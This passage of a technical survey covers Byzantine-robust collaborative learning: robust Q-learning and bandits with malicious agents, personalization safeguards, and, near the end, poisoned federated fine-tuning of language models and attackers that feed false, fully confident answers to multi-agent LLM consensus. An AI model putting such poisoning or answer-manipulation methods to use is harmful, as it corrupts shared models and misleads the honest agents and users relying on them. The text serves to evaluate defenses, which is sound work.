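However, more data does not increase the proportion of the lone agent's error that collaboration removes. All three errors shrink as 1/√T, so the attacked group's error is always about (1/√N + ε) times the lone agent's. With 100 agents, a tenth of them Byzantine, the group's error is about a fifth of the lone agent's, compared with a tenth if all are honest. Adding agents stops helping at around 1/ε² agents, as in mean estimation.

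Maity and Mitra prove that no method can avoid an attack term of order ε/√T. They reduce the problem to one state and one action, with rewards that follow a bell curve, so learning the table entry amounts to estimating a mean. The earlier argument about two overlapping bell curves then shows that, in one of the two cases, the error is of order ε/((1 − γ)√T) with probability at least 1/4, even if the server sees every raw reward.

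They call the upper and lower bounds nearly matching, which is accurate for ε and T but not for the other quantities. The upper bound grows as 1/(1 − γ)^(5/2) and the lower bound only as 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, this difference alone is a factor of about 32. The lower bound also lacks λ, which they hope to add.

The theorem also requires a minimum group size, which is 35 agents for 12 pairs, 10,000 steps and a 5% chance of failure. This would exclude the groups of 10 and 13 in the policy-gradient experiments. The theorem assumes that all agents face the same environment, so it doesn't cover the permanent error caused by differences between honest agents.

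A variant of the method allows each agent to visit only some of the states, so collaboration can provide values that an agent could never learn alone. But attackers must be a minority among the agents that report on each state-action pair, not just in the whole group. If 30 honest agents can reach a state and 40 attackers report on it, the server cannot learn that state's values reliably, even in a network of 2,000 agents.

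### Why steps matter more than samples kept

The basic theorem assumes that an agent's samples are independent, but consecutive steps in an environment are correlated. To extend the result, Maity and Mitra let each agent keep only every τ-th step, with τ large enough that the remaining steps are nearly independent. They tested this on a task with six states and two actions. The group had 1,600 agents, 0.25% of them attackers, and the theory gave τ = 140.

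| Steps kept | Steps taken to keep 2,880 | Error with 2,880 kept | Error with 8,400 taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 2,880 | 0.0441 | 0.0215 |
| Every 4th | 11,520 | 0.0374 | 0.0565 |
| Every 140th | 403,200 | 0.0373 | 4.982 |

Discarding steps makes the error far worse for the same number of steps taken, because an agent that keeps only 60 of its 8,400 steps has no data for most pairs in a given epoch. Matching the runs by samples kept would instead favor discarding, which then has a slightly lower error but uses 140 times as much experience.

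The same experiment gives the paper's clearest figures on group size. When agents kept every 140th step and 0.25% of them were attackers, the error fell from 0.0373 with 1,600 agents to 0.0269 with 4,800. This 28% reduction is smaller than the 38% predicted by the error formula above with constants dropped. The error was lower still, at 0.0215, for the 1,600 agents that kept all 8,400 steps.

### A falling error is not a comparison with training alone

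The fall from 0.0373 to 0.0269 shows that a large attacked group benefits from becoming larger, but not how much any agent gained by joining, because neither result comes from an agent working alone. The experiments in four environments from Gymnasium, a standard collection of reinforcement-learning tasks, have the same limitation. The section on the benefit of collaboration compares groups of 1,600 to 4,800 agents, again with 0.25% attackers, and includes no single-agent run.

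| Environment | Error with 1,600 agents | Error with 4,800 agents |
|---|---|---|
| CliffWalking | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| FrozenLake | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Taxi | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Blackjack | 0.19 | 0.16 |

If the error fell as 1/√N, it would drop by 42%. It fell by about half in the first two environments and by much less in the others. The Taxi figures are also hard to reconcile with the error of 0.51 that the paper gives elsewhere for 1,600 agents with no attackers. Together they would mean that the attack reduced the error, so the two figures may come from different runs or settings.

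These curves cannot be extrapolated back to one agent. In FrozenLake, the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, so all true values lie between 0 and 1. Under 1/√N scaling, a single agent's error would be 40 times the error of 1,600 agents, or 8.4. Even an untrained agent, with its table still at zero, would have an error of at most 1.

A single-agent run would need less than a thousandth of the samples that the smallest group uses, but it would have to use different settings. In these experiments, each agent draws one sample per pair in each of 120 epochs, and the server replaces the whole table after each epoch. This works for 1,600 agents because their average is already precise. A lone agent with the same settings would base each new entry on one noisy sample, and by the last epoch it would have discarded the previous 119. Averaging all 120 would reduce the noise in the rewards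 by a factor of about 11, so an untuned baseline could greatly exaggerate the gain from collaboration.

The attackers were also few. With 0.25% attackers, the group would need about 160,000 agents before the attack term in the formula matched the noise term. The attackers did send extreme values, either a million or minus a million, whichever did more harm, and plain averaging failed in a separate test with only 0.1% attackers. The results therefore show that the method withstands extreme false values from a few agents, but they are weaker evidence of how it would perform if a tenth or a fifth of the agents sent carefully chosen false values.

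Table error also does not determine return. An agent with inaccurate values still acts optimally if the best action in each state has the highest entry. Nor does a small error ensure a good policy. At γ = 0.9, a table error of 0.1 guarantees only that the policy's expected return is within 2 of the best possible, a useless bound in FrozenLake, where returns never exceed 1. An evaluator should therefore also have the agents act on the learned table and report their returns.

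### Bandits and advice that an agent can test

A bandit problem is reinforcement learning with a single state. The agent repeatedly chooses among K options, called arms, each with an unknown average reward. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best arm. A lone agent has to try every worse arm often enough to rule it out, so its regret after T choices is of order K · log(T)/Δ, where Δ is the gap in average reward between the best arm and the others. The agent eventually finds the best arm on its own, so collaboration only helps it do so faster. Regret measures this speedup well because it adds up the reward lost while the agent is learning.

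*Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2020) studies n honest and m malicious agents choosing among K arms. Each honest agent explores a permanent set of about K/n arms, plus two others that can change. From time to time it asks a random agent for a recommendation, and an honest agent recommends the arm it has recently chosen most. The recommended arm replaces the worse of the two changeable arms. The best arm can therefore spread through the group without any agent having to explore all K.

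An older version of this algorithm trusted every recommendation. Vial and colleagues proved that a single malicious agent then cancels the benefit of collaborating. If that agent recommends arms at random, every honest agent eventually explores all the bad arms, and the regret returns to order K regardless of the number of honest agents.

Their remedy is to block agents that give bad advice. If a recommended arm does not become the agent's most-used arm in the next phase, the agent ignores whoever recommended it for a period that grows with time. With the usual setting, a bad recommendation in phase 10 leads to a block until phase 100, and one in phase 100 to a block until phase 10,000. Early mistakes by honest agents are soon forgiven, while a persistent liar gets only a few chances. In the long run each malicious agent can add only a limited number of arms to explore, and regret is of order

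(m + K/n) · log(T)/Δ.

Sharing therefore helps when m + K/n < K, or equivalently when m < K(1 − 1/n). The table shows the factor that multiplies log(T)/Δ for 100 arms.

| Group | Factor |
|---|---|
| One agent alone | 100 |
| 20 honest and 10 malicious agents | 15 |
| The 20 honest agents only | 5 |
| 30 honest agents | 3.3 |

The attacked group keeps 89% (85/95) of the gain relative to the honest-only group, and 88% relative to the all-honest group. By this rate, sharing would still help with up to 94 malicious agents, nearly five times the number of honest ones. An aggregation rule could never tolerate such a majority because it has to judge updates by comparing them with each other, whereas a bandit agent can try a recommended arm and observe the reward.

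The constants reduce this advantage. If all the suboptimal arms are equally bad, the full theorem replaces 15 with 42, compared with 99 for the lone agent and 6 for the honest-only group. The share of the collaboration gain that is kept is then 61%, and the theorem no longer guarantees any benefit once there are 29 malicious agents.

Joining also carries a risk that a lone agent does not face. If no honest agent has the best arm in its permanent set, the group may lose that arm for good, and regret then grows in proportion to T. When 20 honest agents each pick five of 100 arms at random, the best arm is in none of their sets 36% of the time. With 15 arms each, this falls to 4%, but the agents must explore more.

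Vial and colleagues' experiments include both baselines that an evaluation needs: agents that never communicate, and agents that know from the start whom to ignore. With 25 honest agents, ten malicious ones and 100 arms, blocking kept more than half of the reduction in regret that the fully informed agents achieved over the isolated ones. It also had less than half the regret of the older algorithm. However, the experimenters redrew the permanent sets of arms until at least one honest agent had the best arm. Without this step, no honest agent would have had the best arm in about 36% of draws, and the average results would have been worse.

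### When honest agents block each other

These results assume that every agent can ask every other. Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2022), in *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs*, showed that the same blocking rule can fail badly in other networks. Their example is a line of honest agents, each connected to its immediate neighbours and to one malicious agent. The best arm has to travel along the line, and the agents in the far half start with only bad arms. The attack turns two honest neighbours, A and B, against each other, where A is nearer to the source of good advice:

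1. In phase 256, the malicious agent recommends a mediocre arm to B.
2. In the next phase, B asks A, which has only bad arms and honestly recommends one of them.
3. B finds the mediocre arm better, treats A's advice as bad, and blocks A until phase 258², or 66,564.
4. When the block ends, the malicious agent does the same to the next pair along the line. The new block lasts until phase 66,566², or about 4.4 billion.

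Each block roughly squares the phase number, so the time for the best arm to reach the end of the line can grow doubly exponentially with the line's length. This exact sequence is unlikely, especially on longer lines, but the delay grows so fast that the last agent's expected regret is still enormous, far higher than if it ignored the network.

The attack works because B judges A just after B's own favourite arm has changed. Vial and colleagues therefore revised the rule so that an agent blocks another only if the recommended arm has seen little use and the blocking agent's own favourite has stayed the same for some time. In the example, B has only just switched to the mediocre arm, so it does not block A.

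Under this rule, the regret formula for each agent includes only the malicious agents among its neighbours. With 100 arms and 20 honest agents, the factor is 7 for an agent with two malicious neighbours and 5 for an agent with none, even if there are ten malicious agents elsewhere. The harm stays local because honest neighbours eventually recommend only the best arm, whatever advice they receive. This requires the honest agents to form a connected network without links through malicious ones.

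The regret bounds in both theorems also include a fixed term for the time before the best arm has spread. If all 30 agents are connected, each has five permanent arms and the gap is 0.1, this term is about 4 × 10²¹ under the earlier rule and about a million under the revised one, with constants dropped. Regret over 100,000 choices with rewards between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 100,000, so neither theorem guarantees a benefit from sharing on that scale, and the evidence for one comes from experiments.

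Vial and colleagues repeated their earlier experiment on random networks, in which each pair of agents was connected with probability 1, 1/2 or 1/4. Against malicious agents that recommended the least-explored bad arms, the earlier rule did worse than no communication when the probability was 1/4. The revised rule beat both isolated agents and the algorithm without blocking at all three probabilities. When every agent was connected to every other, the earlier rule had lower average regret than the revised one, because it blocks malicious agents sooner and recommendations of the best arm spread quickly anyway.

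## Limiting how far an agent relies on its peers

An agent that also trains a model on its own data alone can always fall back on that model, so in principle no agent needs to be worse off for having joined the collaboration. But the agent must decide which model to trust, often with few examples, and every safeguard uses computation or data, or reduces the gain from collaborating.

| Safeguard | How it limits reliance on peers | Main cost | Can it return exactly the agent's own model? |
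|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the better of two models | Held-back local data decide between them | A second training run | Yes |
| Tune the collaboration level λ | Held-back local data decide how much to share | One run per candidate level | Only if 0 is a candidate |
| Tie a personal model to the group's | A penalty on the distance between them | A second model on each agent | Only if the penalty can be zero |
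| Share a representation, keep output layers private | Peers affect only the shared part | The shared part stays exposed to attack | No |
| Clip peers' models around one's own | Each peer has a limited pull per round | Slower learning from honest peers | Only with a radius of 0 |

### Choosing on a few validation examples

The simplest safeguard is for the agent to train its own model as well as the group's, score both on validation data and keep the better one. If an attack has reduced the group's model to guessing, 20 validation examples are usually enough to reject it. Smaller differences take more examples to detect. Suppose that on 10% of cases only the agent's own model is right, on 5% only the group's model is right, and on the rest both are right or both are wrong. The agent's own model is then 5 percentage points more accurate. With 20 validation examples and a coin flip for ties,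 the agent picks the worse model 29% of the time and loses 1.4 points of accuracy on average. With 100 examples it picks the worse model about 10% of the time, and with 500 almost never.

Tuning λ works the same way but with more candidates, and each extra candidate makes it more likely that a poor setting scores best by chance. The agent also can't train on the held-back examples unless it retrains on all its data after choosing. Validation catches only errors that show up in the validation data, so it misses backdoors and damage on kinds of cases the agent has never seen.

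### Adapting the group's model

Early work tried to repair the group's model instead of rejecting it. Yu and colleagues tested this in 2020 on the Reddit users described earlier and on photographs divided among 100 participants. Before any repair, and with no attackers, the averaged photograph model performed worse than the participant's own model for one participant, and the median model did so for 34.

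Yu and colleagues then had each participant adapt the finished model to local data. Participants could retrain the whole model, retrain only the top layer, or retrain with a penalty for changing either important parameters or the model's predictions. On the photographs, every adapted model beat the local one. On word prediction, the averaged model, once adapted, was still worse than the local one for only 28 of about 79,000 users, but the adapted median model was worse for 14,809, or 19%. Yu and colleagues suspect that the median had excluded these users from training so completely that its model was a bad starting point.

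They describe the improvements as making up for the accuracy lost to robust aggregation, but on average adaptation recovered only part of it. Adaptation gained 2.1 points on word prediction, where the median had lowered accuracy by 2.8, and 6.3 points on the photographs, where the median had lowered it by 11.9. The counts also appear to use each participant's best result from the four techniques, without separate validation data for choosing among them.

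### A personal model tied to the group's

Adaptation after training leaves open how far the personal model should move from the group's. Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, made this an explicit choice. Each agent helps to train a group model w in the usual way, and also trains a personal model v that minimises

F(v) + (a/2)‖v − w‖²,

where F is the agent's own loss and a is the strength of the tie. At a = 0 the agent trains alone, and as a grows, v approaches w. The method needs no extra communication, but each agent has to store and train a second model.

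In mean estimation, where F(v) = ½(v − ŷ)² and ŷ is the agent's own average, the solution is v = (ŷ + aw)/(1 + a). This is the mixture from the earlier analysis with λ = a/(1 + a), and the best a likewise falls as agents have more local data, differ more from each other or face stronger attacks. Ditto by itself doesn't limit how far attackers can move the personal model. If they move w by 1,000, even a weak tie of a = 0.1 moves the personal model by 91.

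The experiments are unusually useful because they include local training under every attack. In the table, attackers scale up their updates enough to dominate a plain average. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and FEMNIST contains handwritten characters divided by writer. Scores are average accuracy in percent on honest devices. The share of the gain is calculated with Ditto without attackers as the honest reference.

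| Dataset | Attackers | Alone | Plain average | Ditto | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | None | 87.6 | 91.1 | 94.3 | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 87.7 | 75.3 | 92.1 | 67% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20% | 87.4 | 55.1 | 90.2 | 41% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50% | 87.6 | 27.5 | 87.3 | −4% |
| FEMNIST | None | 62.8 | 80.4 | 83.4 | 100% |
| FEMNIST | 10% | 62.2 | 51.7 | 68.5 | 30% |
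| FEMNIST | 15% | 62.1 | 48.7 | 65.0 | 14% |
| FEMNIST | 20% | 62.0 | 31.4 | 61.3 | −3% |

Ditto avoids the collapse seen with plain averaging, and its worst result is less than a point below training alone. But much of the gain disappears at moderate levels of attack. A small loss in the worst case is also to be expected, because no agent could choose to train alone. Agents with enough validation data chose among three strengths for their ties to peers, the lowest being 0.05, and those with fewer than four validation examples used a fixed strength. A real agent would have to work out for itself whether an attack was strong, but Li and colleagues assumed that every agent knew, and gave agents weaker ties to choose from when it was.

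Training the group model with a robust rule helps. With 20% attackers on FEMNIST, a group model trained with clipped updates scored 6.1%, while Ditto combined with the same clipping scored 67.2%, about 5 points above training alone. A personal model can do well even when the group model fails, because it trains throughout the run and can pick up useful information before the attack degrades the group model. For the same reason, training both models together did better than adapting the final group model afterwards.

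Later methods keep the same penalty. *FL-GUARD* (2024) reduces the influence of the group's model when that model does much worse on local data. *One-Bit Model Aggregation for Differentially Private and Byzantine-Robust Personalized Federated Learning* (Lan, Xiao and Zhang, 2025) combines the penalty with messages of one bit per parameter, so an attacker cannot exaggerate the size of its update.

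### A fixed limit on the distance

*Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (Duan and Wang, 2022) limits the agent's reliance on its peers by leaving the distance in the penalty unsquared, so the agent minimises F(v) + b‖v − w‖. In mean estimation, an agent whose own average lies within b of the group's value adopts that value. Otherwise it moves exactly b towards it. Attackers therefore cannot move the agent more than b from its own average, however far they drag the group's value.

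Suppose all honest agents except a few unusual ones have true means within δ standard errors of a common centre. With constants and logarithms dropped, the squared error of an agent in the main group, relative to training alone, is

1/n + min(δ², 1) + (f/n)²,

where f counts the unusual agents as well as the attackers. The first and last terms are the rate for identical data. The middle term grows as the agents become less alike, but it never exceeds the error of a lone agent. The agents do not need to know δ or f.

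Duan and Wang call this a safety net, but how well it protects an agent depends on the constants. If the limit b is c standard errors and the group's value is far away, an agent's expected squared error is 1 + c² times what it would be alone. A limit of one standard error doubles it. In their theorem, b is about 19 standard errors for 20 agents, which allows a squared error about 360 times as large. They advise tuning the constant in practice, which again takes data.

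*Multi-task Linear Regression without Eigenvalue Lower Bounds* (Kim, 2026) extends the idea to regression problems in which an agent's data contain little information about some parameters. Its penalty measures how much two models' predictions differ on the agent's data, not how much their parameters differ. Kim describes the method as performing no worse than independent learning when the tasks are unrelated. The theorem establishes this only for the rate, up to logarithmic factors, so a particular agent can still do worse than it would by learning alone.

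### Sharing a representation and keeping the output layer

Agents whose data require different models may still benefit from the same features. For example, two hospitals might use the same measurements extracted from a scan but weigh them differently. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, September 2026) analyses a method that learns shared features but separate weights for each agent. In each round, every agent fits a private linear output layer, called a head, to the current shared representation. It then computes a gradient for the representation on a separate batch, and the server combines these gradients with a robust rule.

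The guarantee does not include the permanent error that heterogeneity causes in a single shared model. When the representation is right and each agent has fitted its own head, every honest gradient is zero apart from noise, so attackers can no longer disguise harmful gradients as ordinary disagreement between honest agents. The remaining error shrinks with more rounds, more examples per agent or more honest agents.

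This depends on strong assumptions:

- One representation, with a suitable linear head, fits every honest agent's data apart from random noise.
- Training starts close to that representation and stays close.
- Each agent fits its head exactly, and draws two fresh batches in every round.
- The robustness coefficient κ is below a limit that depends on the problem, which in practice means few attackers.

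Toso and colleagues leave open whether the limit on κ is necessary. The earlier *Learning from Similar Linear Representations* (2023) suggests that such conditions can be strict. Its bound improves on training alone only if the fraction of outlier tasks is far below r^(−3/2), where r is the number of shared features. With ten shared features, r^(−3/2) is about 3%.

The new guarantee does not show that an agent gains by joining. Its bound on prediction error contains a term of order max(p, q)/m that does not shrink as agents are added. Here p is the number of parameters in the representation, q is the number in a head, and m is the batch size. A lone agent that fitted both parts to one such batch would normally have an error of order (p + q)/m, which is at most twice that term.

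The main experiments do not settle the matter either, because their baseline is a single robust model for everyone. With 50 honest and five Byzantine agents per round, private heads raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 38 to 42 points, to about 88%. But each agent had pictures from only two of the ten classes, so a private head can learn to ignore the other eight. An agent training alone can do the same, and would get about 50% just by guessing between its two classes. The experiment on predicting exam scores in 139 schools does include a local predictor, but it is only the school's average score. The method's squared error was 0.63, against 0.88 for that average and 0.65 to 0.77 for the common robust model. The relevant comparison would have been a regression fitted to each school's own data.

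### Clipping peers' models around one's own

In a peer-to-peer network, an agent can use its own model as the reference for judging others. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, let agent i update its model by

xᵢ ← xᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · clip(xⱼ − xᵢ, τᵢ),

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight it gives to peer j and τᵢ is the radius, as in centred clipping. If an agent holds 0.7 and its four peers send 0.9, 1.0, 1.4 and −54, then equal weights and a radius of 0.5 give 0.8. The false value moves the result by only 0.1, but it can do so again in the next round.

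One experiment shows how rules meant to protect agents can cut them off from useful peers. Two tightly connected groups of agents were joined by a single link. One group held images of the digits 0 to 4, and the other held 5 to 9. With no attackers, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and a rule that tests each incoming model on local data all left the first group at 50% accuracy, the most it could reach with data on only half of the digits. All three rules had discarded the only update that carried information about the other half. Clipping did about as well as ordinary averaging because it shortens an unusual update but keeps its direction.

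The radius is difficult to set. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, point out that its theoretical value depends on which peers are honest, which the agent doesn't know. In their experiments, He et al. instead used a rule based on the closest neighbours, without a proof for it. Gaucher et al. derive radii that agents can compute, but prove their guarantees only for averaging fixed values, not for training.

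He and colleagues criticised earlier peer-to-peer methods for lacking evidence that they beat training alone. Their own main experiments don't provide this evidence either, because they compare clipping with other rules and with ideal averaging, but not with training alone.

### The argument that judging peers requires knowing the answer

Raynal and Troncoso (2024) argue in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* that any agent that filters its peers' updates can reliably recognise bad ones only if it has little to learn from good ones. They define an agent's learning potential as the improvement it would get from having everyone's data instead of only its own.

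For rules that judge an update by its distance from a reference, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose an agent could choose the reference and the threshold so well that the rule accepted every helpful update and no harmful one.
2. The agent could then generate updates itself, at random if necessary, and keep those the rule accepts.
3. By applying them, it could train the best possible model without any peers.
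4. An agent that still has something to learn therefore cannot sort perfectly, and an attacker can find harmful updates that pass.

A different argument applies to rules that judge an update by its effect on the loss, which an agent can measure only on its own data. The measurement is accurate only if those data represent the whole distribution well, and in that case the agent could learn a nearly optimal model from them alone. Otherwise, the agent has much to learn from its peers but misjudges updates that concern cases missing from its data.

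To test the first argument, Raynal and Troncoso trained digit classifiers with 18 honest agents and two attackers that tried to replace every model with zeros. When each agent clipped around its own model, a radius of 0.5 blocked most of the attack, but the agents learned nothing in 50 passes over the data, even without an attack. With a radius of 5, they learned quickly when nobody attacked, but the attackers took almost complete control when they were present. Computing the radius from the differences between peers was worse, because attackers could nearly triple the radius by sending divergent models.

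They also attacked a diabetes predictor trained by ten agents, two of them malicious. Its 32% error rate equalled the best result of the study they were reproducing, but the model predicted "no diabetes" for every patient. The constant-answer baseline recommended earlier would have exposed this. The result is only weak evidence that the attack did damage, because they compared it with the original study instead of their own attack-free run. None of these comparisons includes agents training alone.

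For loss-based rules, they gave one of ten agents increasing amounts of data and checked its decisions against the full dataset. With a tenth of the training images, the agent accepted 32% of harmful updates under one rule and 37% under another. Its decisions improved as its learning potential fell, which is consistent with the argument. But all ten agents were honest, and "harmful" meant only that an update failed the same test on the full dataset. The error counts do not distinguish slightly harmful updates, which do little damage if accepted, from disastrous ones.

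### How far the argument reaches

Raynal and Troncoso place Multi-Krum, limits on update length and clipping around one's own model in the distance-based class, and say that the two classes cover all the rules they know of within their scope. They conclude that robustness is possible only by giving up any gain from learning. This is true of perfect robustness, but most rules in this field aim only to limit the harm. With two attackers among 20 agents estimating the same mean, the median in the earlier example keeps at least 88% of the gain without identifying any attackers. Duan and Wang likewise prove that agents with similar data can gain from each other while attackers add only a limited error. How far robustness conflicts with learning then depends on the size of that error.

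One step of the proof also fails for collective rules. If an agent uses some updates to judge others, its success doesn't show that it could have learned alone, only that it could learn with its peers' help. In the example of the disputed label, 18 sources gave one answer and two gave the other. A newcomer with no such examples could tell which answer to believe and would learn something from it. This requires an honest majority with similar data. An agent with unusual data has no such majority, so the objection still largely applies to it.

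A trusted dataset solves part of the problem. Raynal and Troncoso repeated their loss-based experiment with a server that judged updates on its own test set, and found the same pattern. They argue that a test set good enough to judge updates would be good enough to train the model, but their proof relies on data that represent the distribution well enough to judge every possible model at once. An agent comparing two models doesn't need data that good. Testing one model also takes far less data than training one. A thousand representative examples estimate a finished model's accuracy to within about 1.3 points (one standard error, at 80% accuracy), regardless of the model's size, but may be far too few to train a large model.

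The examples must cover the cases that matter. An agent that wants a better model for its own kind of patient has the right examples, though only a few, but one that joins to learn about patients it has never seen cannot check what it receives. A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because an attacker that can observe which updates pass may tailor later updates to that set. The bandit agents described earlier avoid both problems because they collect new evidence about each recommendation.

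### Testing whether the safeguard works

A claim that agents never end up worse off than they would alone has to be tested on each agent, using data that wasn't used to choose λ, the radius or the final model. Three runs are especially informative. In the first, every peer is malicious. No aggregation rule can handle this, but a protected agent should still score close to what it would get by training alone. In the second, all peers are honest but have unrelated data. In the third, the peers are honest and have similar data, which shows how much of the gain from collaboration is lost to the safeguard when it isn't needed.

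The test should use attackers that know how the safeguard works. If an agent compares models once and then keeps updating the winner, an attacker can behave well until the comparison and attack afterward. If agents use messages to choose their ties or radii, the attackers should try to manipulate that choice.

The evaluator also has to decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable, since no finite test can prove that the loss is zero. If exactly one of two models is correct on 15% of cases, ruling out a loss of more than 1 percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 4,000 test examples, even when the measured difference is zero. Few hospitals have that many. Pooling results from several agents narrows the confidence interval, but only supports a claim about their average loss. A hospital with 16 test patients can rule out only a very large loss from joining.

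## Language models that share fine-tuning updates or answers

Language models can collaborate by sharing fine-tuning updates or by exchanging answers. Sharing updates changes the models' weights, as in the collaborative learning of the earlier sections, so a successful attack affects every later answer. When models only exchange answers, their weights stay the same, and an attack affects only the question under discussion. The independent baseline also differs, because a model that fine-tunes alone lacks its peers' data, while a model that answers alone can often make up for the missing messages by using the same amount of computation for more attempts of its own.

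### Combining adapters when some peers are contaminated

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model is expensive, so agents often train low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead. The pretrained weight matrix W₀ stays fixed, and agent k learns a correction BₖAₖ. Here Aₖ reduces the layer's p inputs to r features, with r much smaller than p, and Bₖ maps those features to outputs. He, Chen and Feng (2026), in *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment*, propose a method called CLAIR for honest agents whose adapters use nearly the same features but weight them differently. They call an agent contaminated if its adapter doesn't fit this pattern. CLAIR works as follows:

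1. Each agent fine-tunes on its own data and sends the resulting weights to the server.
2. For every pair of agents, the server subtracts one set of weights from the other, which cancels W₀.
3. It searches for a few shared features that explain most of these differences.
4. It keeps an agent if the shared features explain its differences from at least half of the others.
5. Each remaining agent keeps its own weights along the shared features and takes the group's average in all other directions.

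The guarantee for step 4 requires an honest majority, since contaminated agents could all look alike. Step 5 removes noise only outside the shared features, where honest agents should agree. If h honest agents have equally noisy weights, with the noise spread evenly over all directions, an agent's squared error falls to a fraction

e = 1 − (1 − 1/h)(1 − r/p)

of its error alone. For nine honest agents, p = 50 and r = 2, e is 0.15. This assumes that the server knows the shared features exactly. Estimating them adds error, as do small differences between the honest agents' features. If this extra squared error is a fraction c of the lone agent's, CLAIR provably beats local fine-tuning when

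√e + √c < 1.

In the example, c can be as high as 0.38. An agent can't check the condition directly, because both fractions depend on the true weights, which it doesn't know.

In a simulation with linear models, 8 of 20 agents were contaminated. With p = 50, CLAIR cut the average squared error from 10.0 for local training to 4.7, while plain averaging raised it to 213. Averaging only the honest agents still gave 201, because their correct weights differ. With three honest agents, two contaminated ones and p = 10, CLAIR reduced the error by only 1%.

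He and colleagues also tested CLAIR on a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. The task was to recognise a repeated string of letters and continue it. Nine agents were honest, and a tenth had trained on a mismatched copying task. The table gives the honest agents' average accuracy in percent over 100 runs.

| Honest agents' tasks | Local fine-tuning | Average of all ten | Average of the nine honest agents | CLAIR |
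|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 78.27 | 62.94 | 79.17 | 78.48 |
| Different | 77.77 | 75.96 | 76.96 | 77.90 |

On identical tasks, honest averaging gains 0.90 points over local fine-tuning, and CLAIR keeps 0.21 points (23%) of that gain. On different tasks, honest averaging does worse than local fine-tuning, so there is no gain to keep, but CLAIR still scores 0.13 points higher than local fine-tuning.

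The local baseline uses the same amount of training computation as CLAIR, since each agent trains once on its own 2,000 sequences and CLAIR adds work only on the server. But each agent made just one pass over its data (40 steps), and a lone agent that trained for longer might gain more than 0.2 points. The contaminated agent was also more like a misplaced participant than an attacker. The experiment doesn't test an attacker that knows the threshold in step 4 and could keep its differences just below it.

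### Larger models without a lone-agent baseline

Tests on larger models often lack the local baseline. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B with up to half of the agents training on harmful examples. In one setting, the model scored 90.8% on a rule-based safety check when all agents were honest. When 30% were malicious, it scored 51.7% with plain averaging, 51.5% with the trimmed mean and 60.2% with Multi-Krum. The best version of the paper's own defence scored 91.9%. It uses a classifier trained in advance on labelled examples of honest and malicious updates.

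The attack did not lower the model's helpfulness score, which was 2.72 with all agents honest and 3.18 with plain averaging under attack, so an evaluator who measured only helpfulness would have missed the damage.

The main comparisons don't include an agent that fine-tuned alone. Such an agent would receive no harmful updates, so it might be just as safe without any defence. If so, an honest agent would benefit from joining only if it got a more helpful model, and these results can't show whether it did.

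*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared four defences on news classification, with five honest agents and two malicious ones. With a model of 0.5 billion parameters, the paper's own method reached 89.0% accuracy, Multi-Krum 85.7% and FoolsGold, which penalises agents whose updates are too alike, 88.0%. The comparison includes neither an agent training alone nor a run without attackers, so it can't show how much the attack reduced accuracy or whether any agent gained by joining. The "local accuracy" of 85.0% listed for the paper's method doesn't fill this gap, because those local models start each round from the shared one. FoolsGold came second even though it gave one honest agent almost no weight in most rounds, so a good overall score doesn't show that every honest agent influenced the shared model.

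### Filtering other agents' answers

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, study agents that exchange answers over a peer-to-peer network. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent first answers the question and has its own model rate that answer from 0 to 1. It then repeats three steps, six times in the experiments:

1. **Score.** The agent receives its neighbours' answers and rates them with its own model, ignoring any confidence the senders report.
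2. **Filter.** Among the answers rated below its own, it discards up to F with the lowest ratings.
3. **Revise.** Its model sees the remaining answers with their ratings, and either changes its own answer or keeps it.

F is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any reliable agent may have. F also counts honest agents with weak models, because their mistakes can look like attacks. The network must be (F + 1)-robust, which means that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. This ensures that every agent keeps at least one neighbour's answer and that filtering cannot split the network into isolated parts. A fully connected network of seven agents meets this condition for F = 3.

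The condition doesn't ensure that the surviving answers are right. Lee and colleagues state that every answer an agent keeps has a rating at least as high as the lowest it gives any reliable agent, but this holds only if the rating agent is reliable. An agent that rates its own wrong answer 0.2 will keep a false answer rated 0.3, even if it rates every reliable neighbour's answer 0.9. In the rating prompt, Lee and colleagues also tell the model to solve the problem first, so an agent that can't solve it will probably judge answers poorly. Raynal and Troncoso make a similar objection to filters that rely on an agent's own model.

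The experiments used four strong honest agents, two weak honest agents and one attacker, except on HMMT, which used four strong agents and three attackers. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions. The table shows accuracy in percent on a fully connected network, before and after the six rounds.

| Test | Strong model | Strong agents, before | Strong agents, after | Weak agents, before | Weak agents, after |
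|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68 | 72 | 42 | 55 |
| Five commonsense tests | Qwen3-4B | 53 | 56 | 50 | 50 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74 | 67 | 67 | 72 |
| HMMT 2025 | GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 93 | – | – |

Weak agents gained 13 points on MATH-500, but strong agents lost 7 points on each competition. On HMMT, a strong agent would have scored higher by keeping its first answer. An earlier method that relies on reported confidence did far worse, with strong agents falling from 78% to 0% on AIME. However, the attack favored the new method, because the attackers claimed complete confidence in answers to unrelated questions instead of sending plausible wrong solutions, which would be a harder test.

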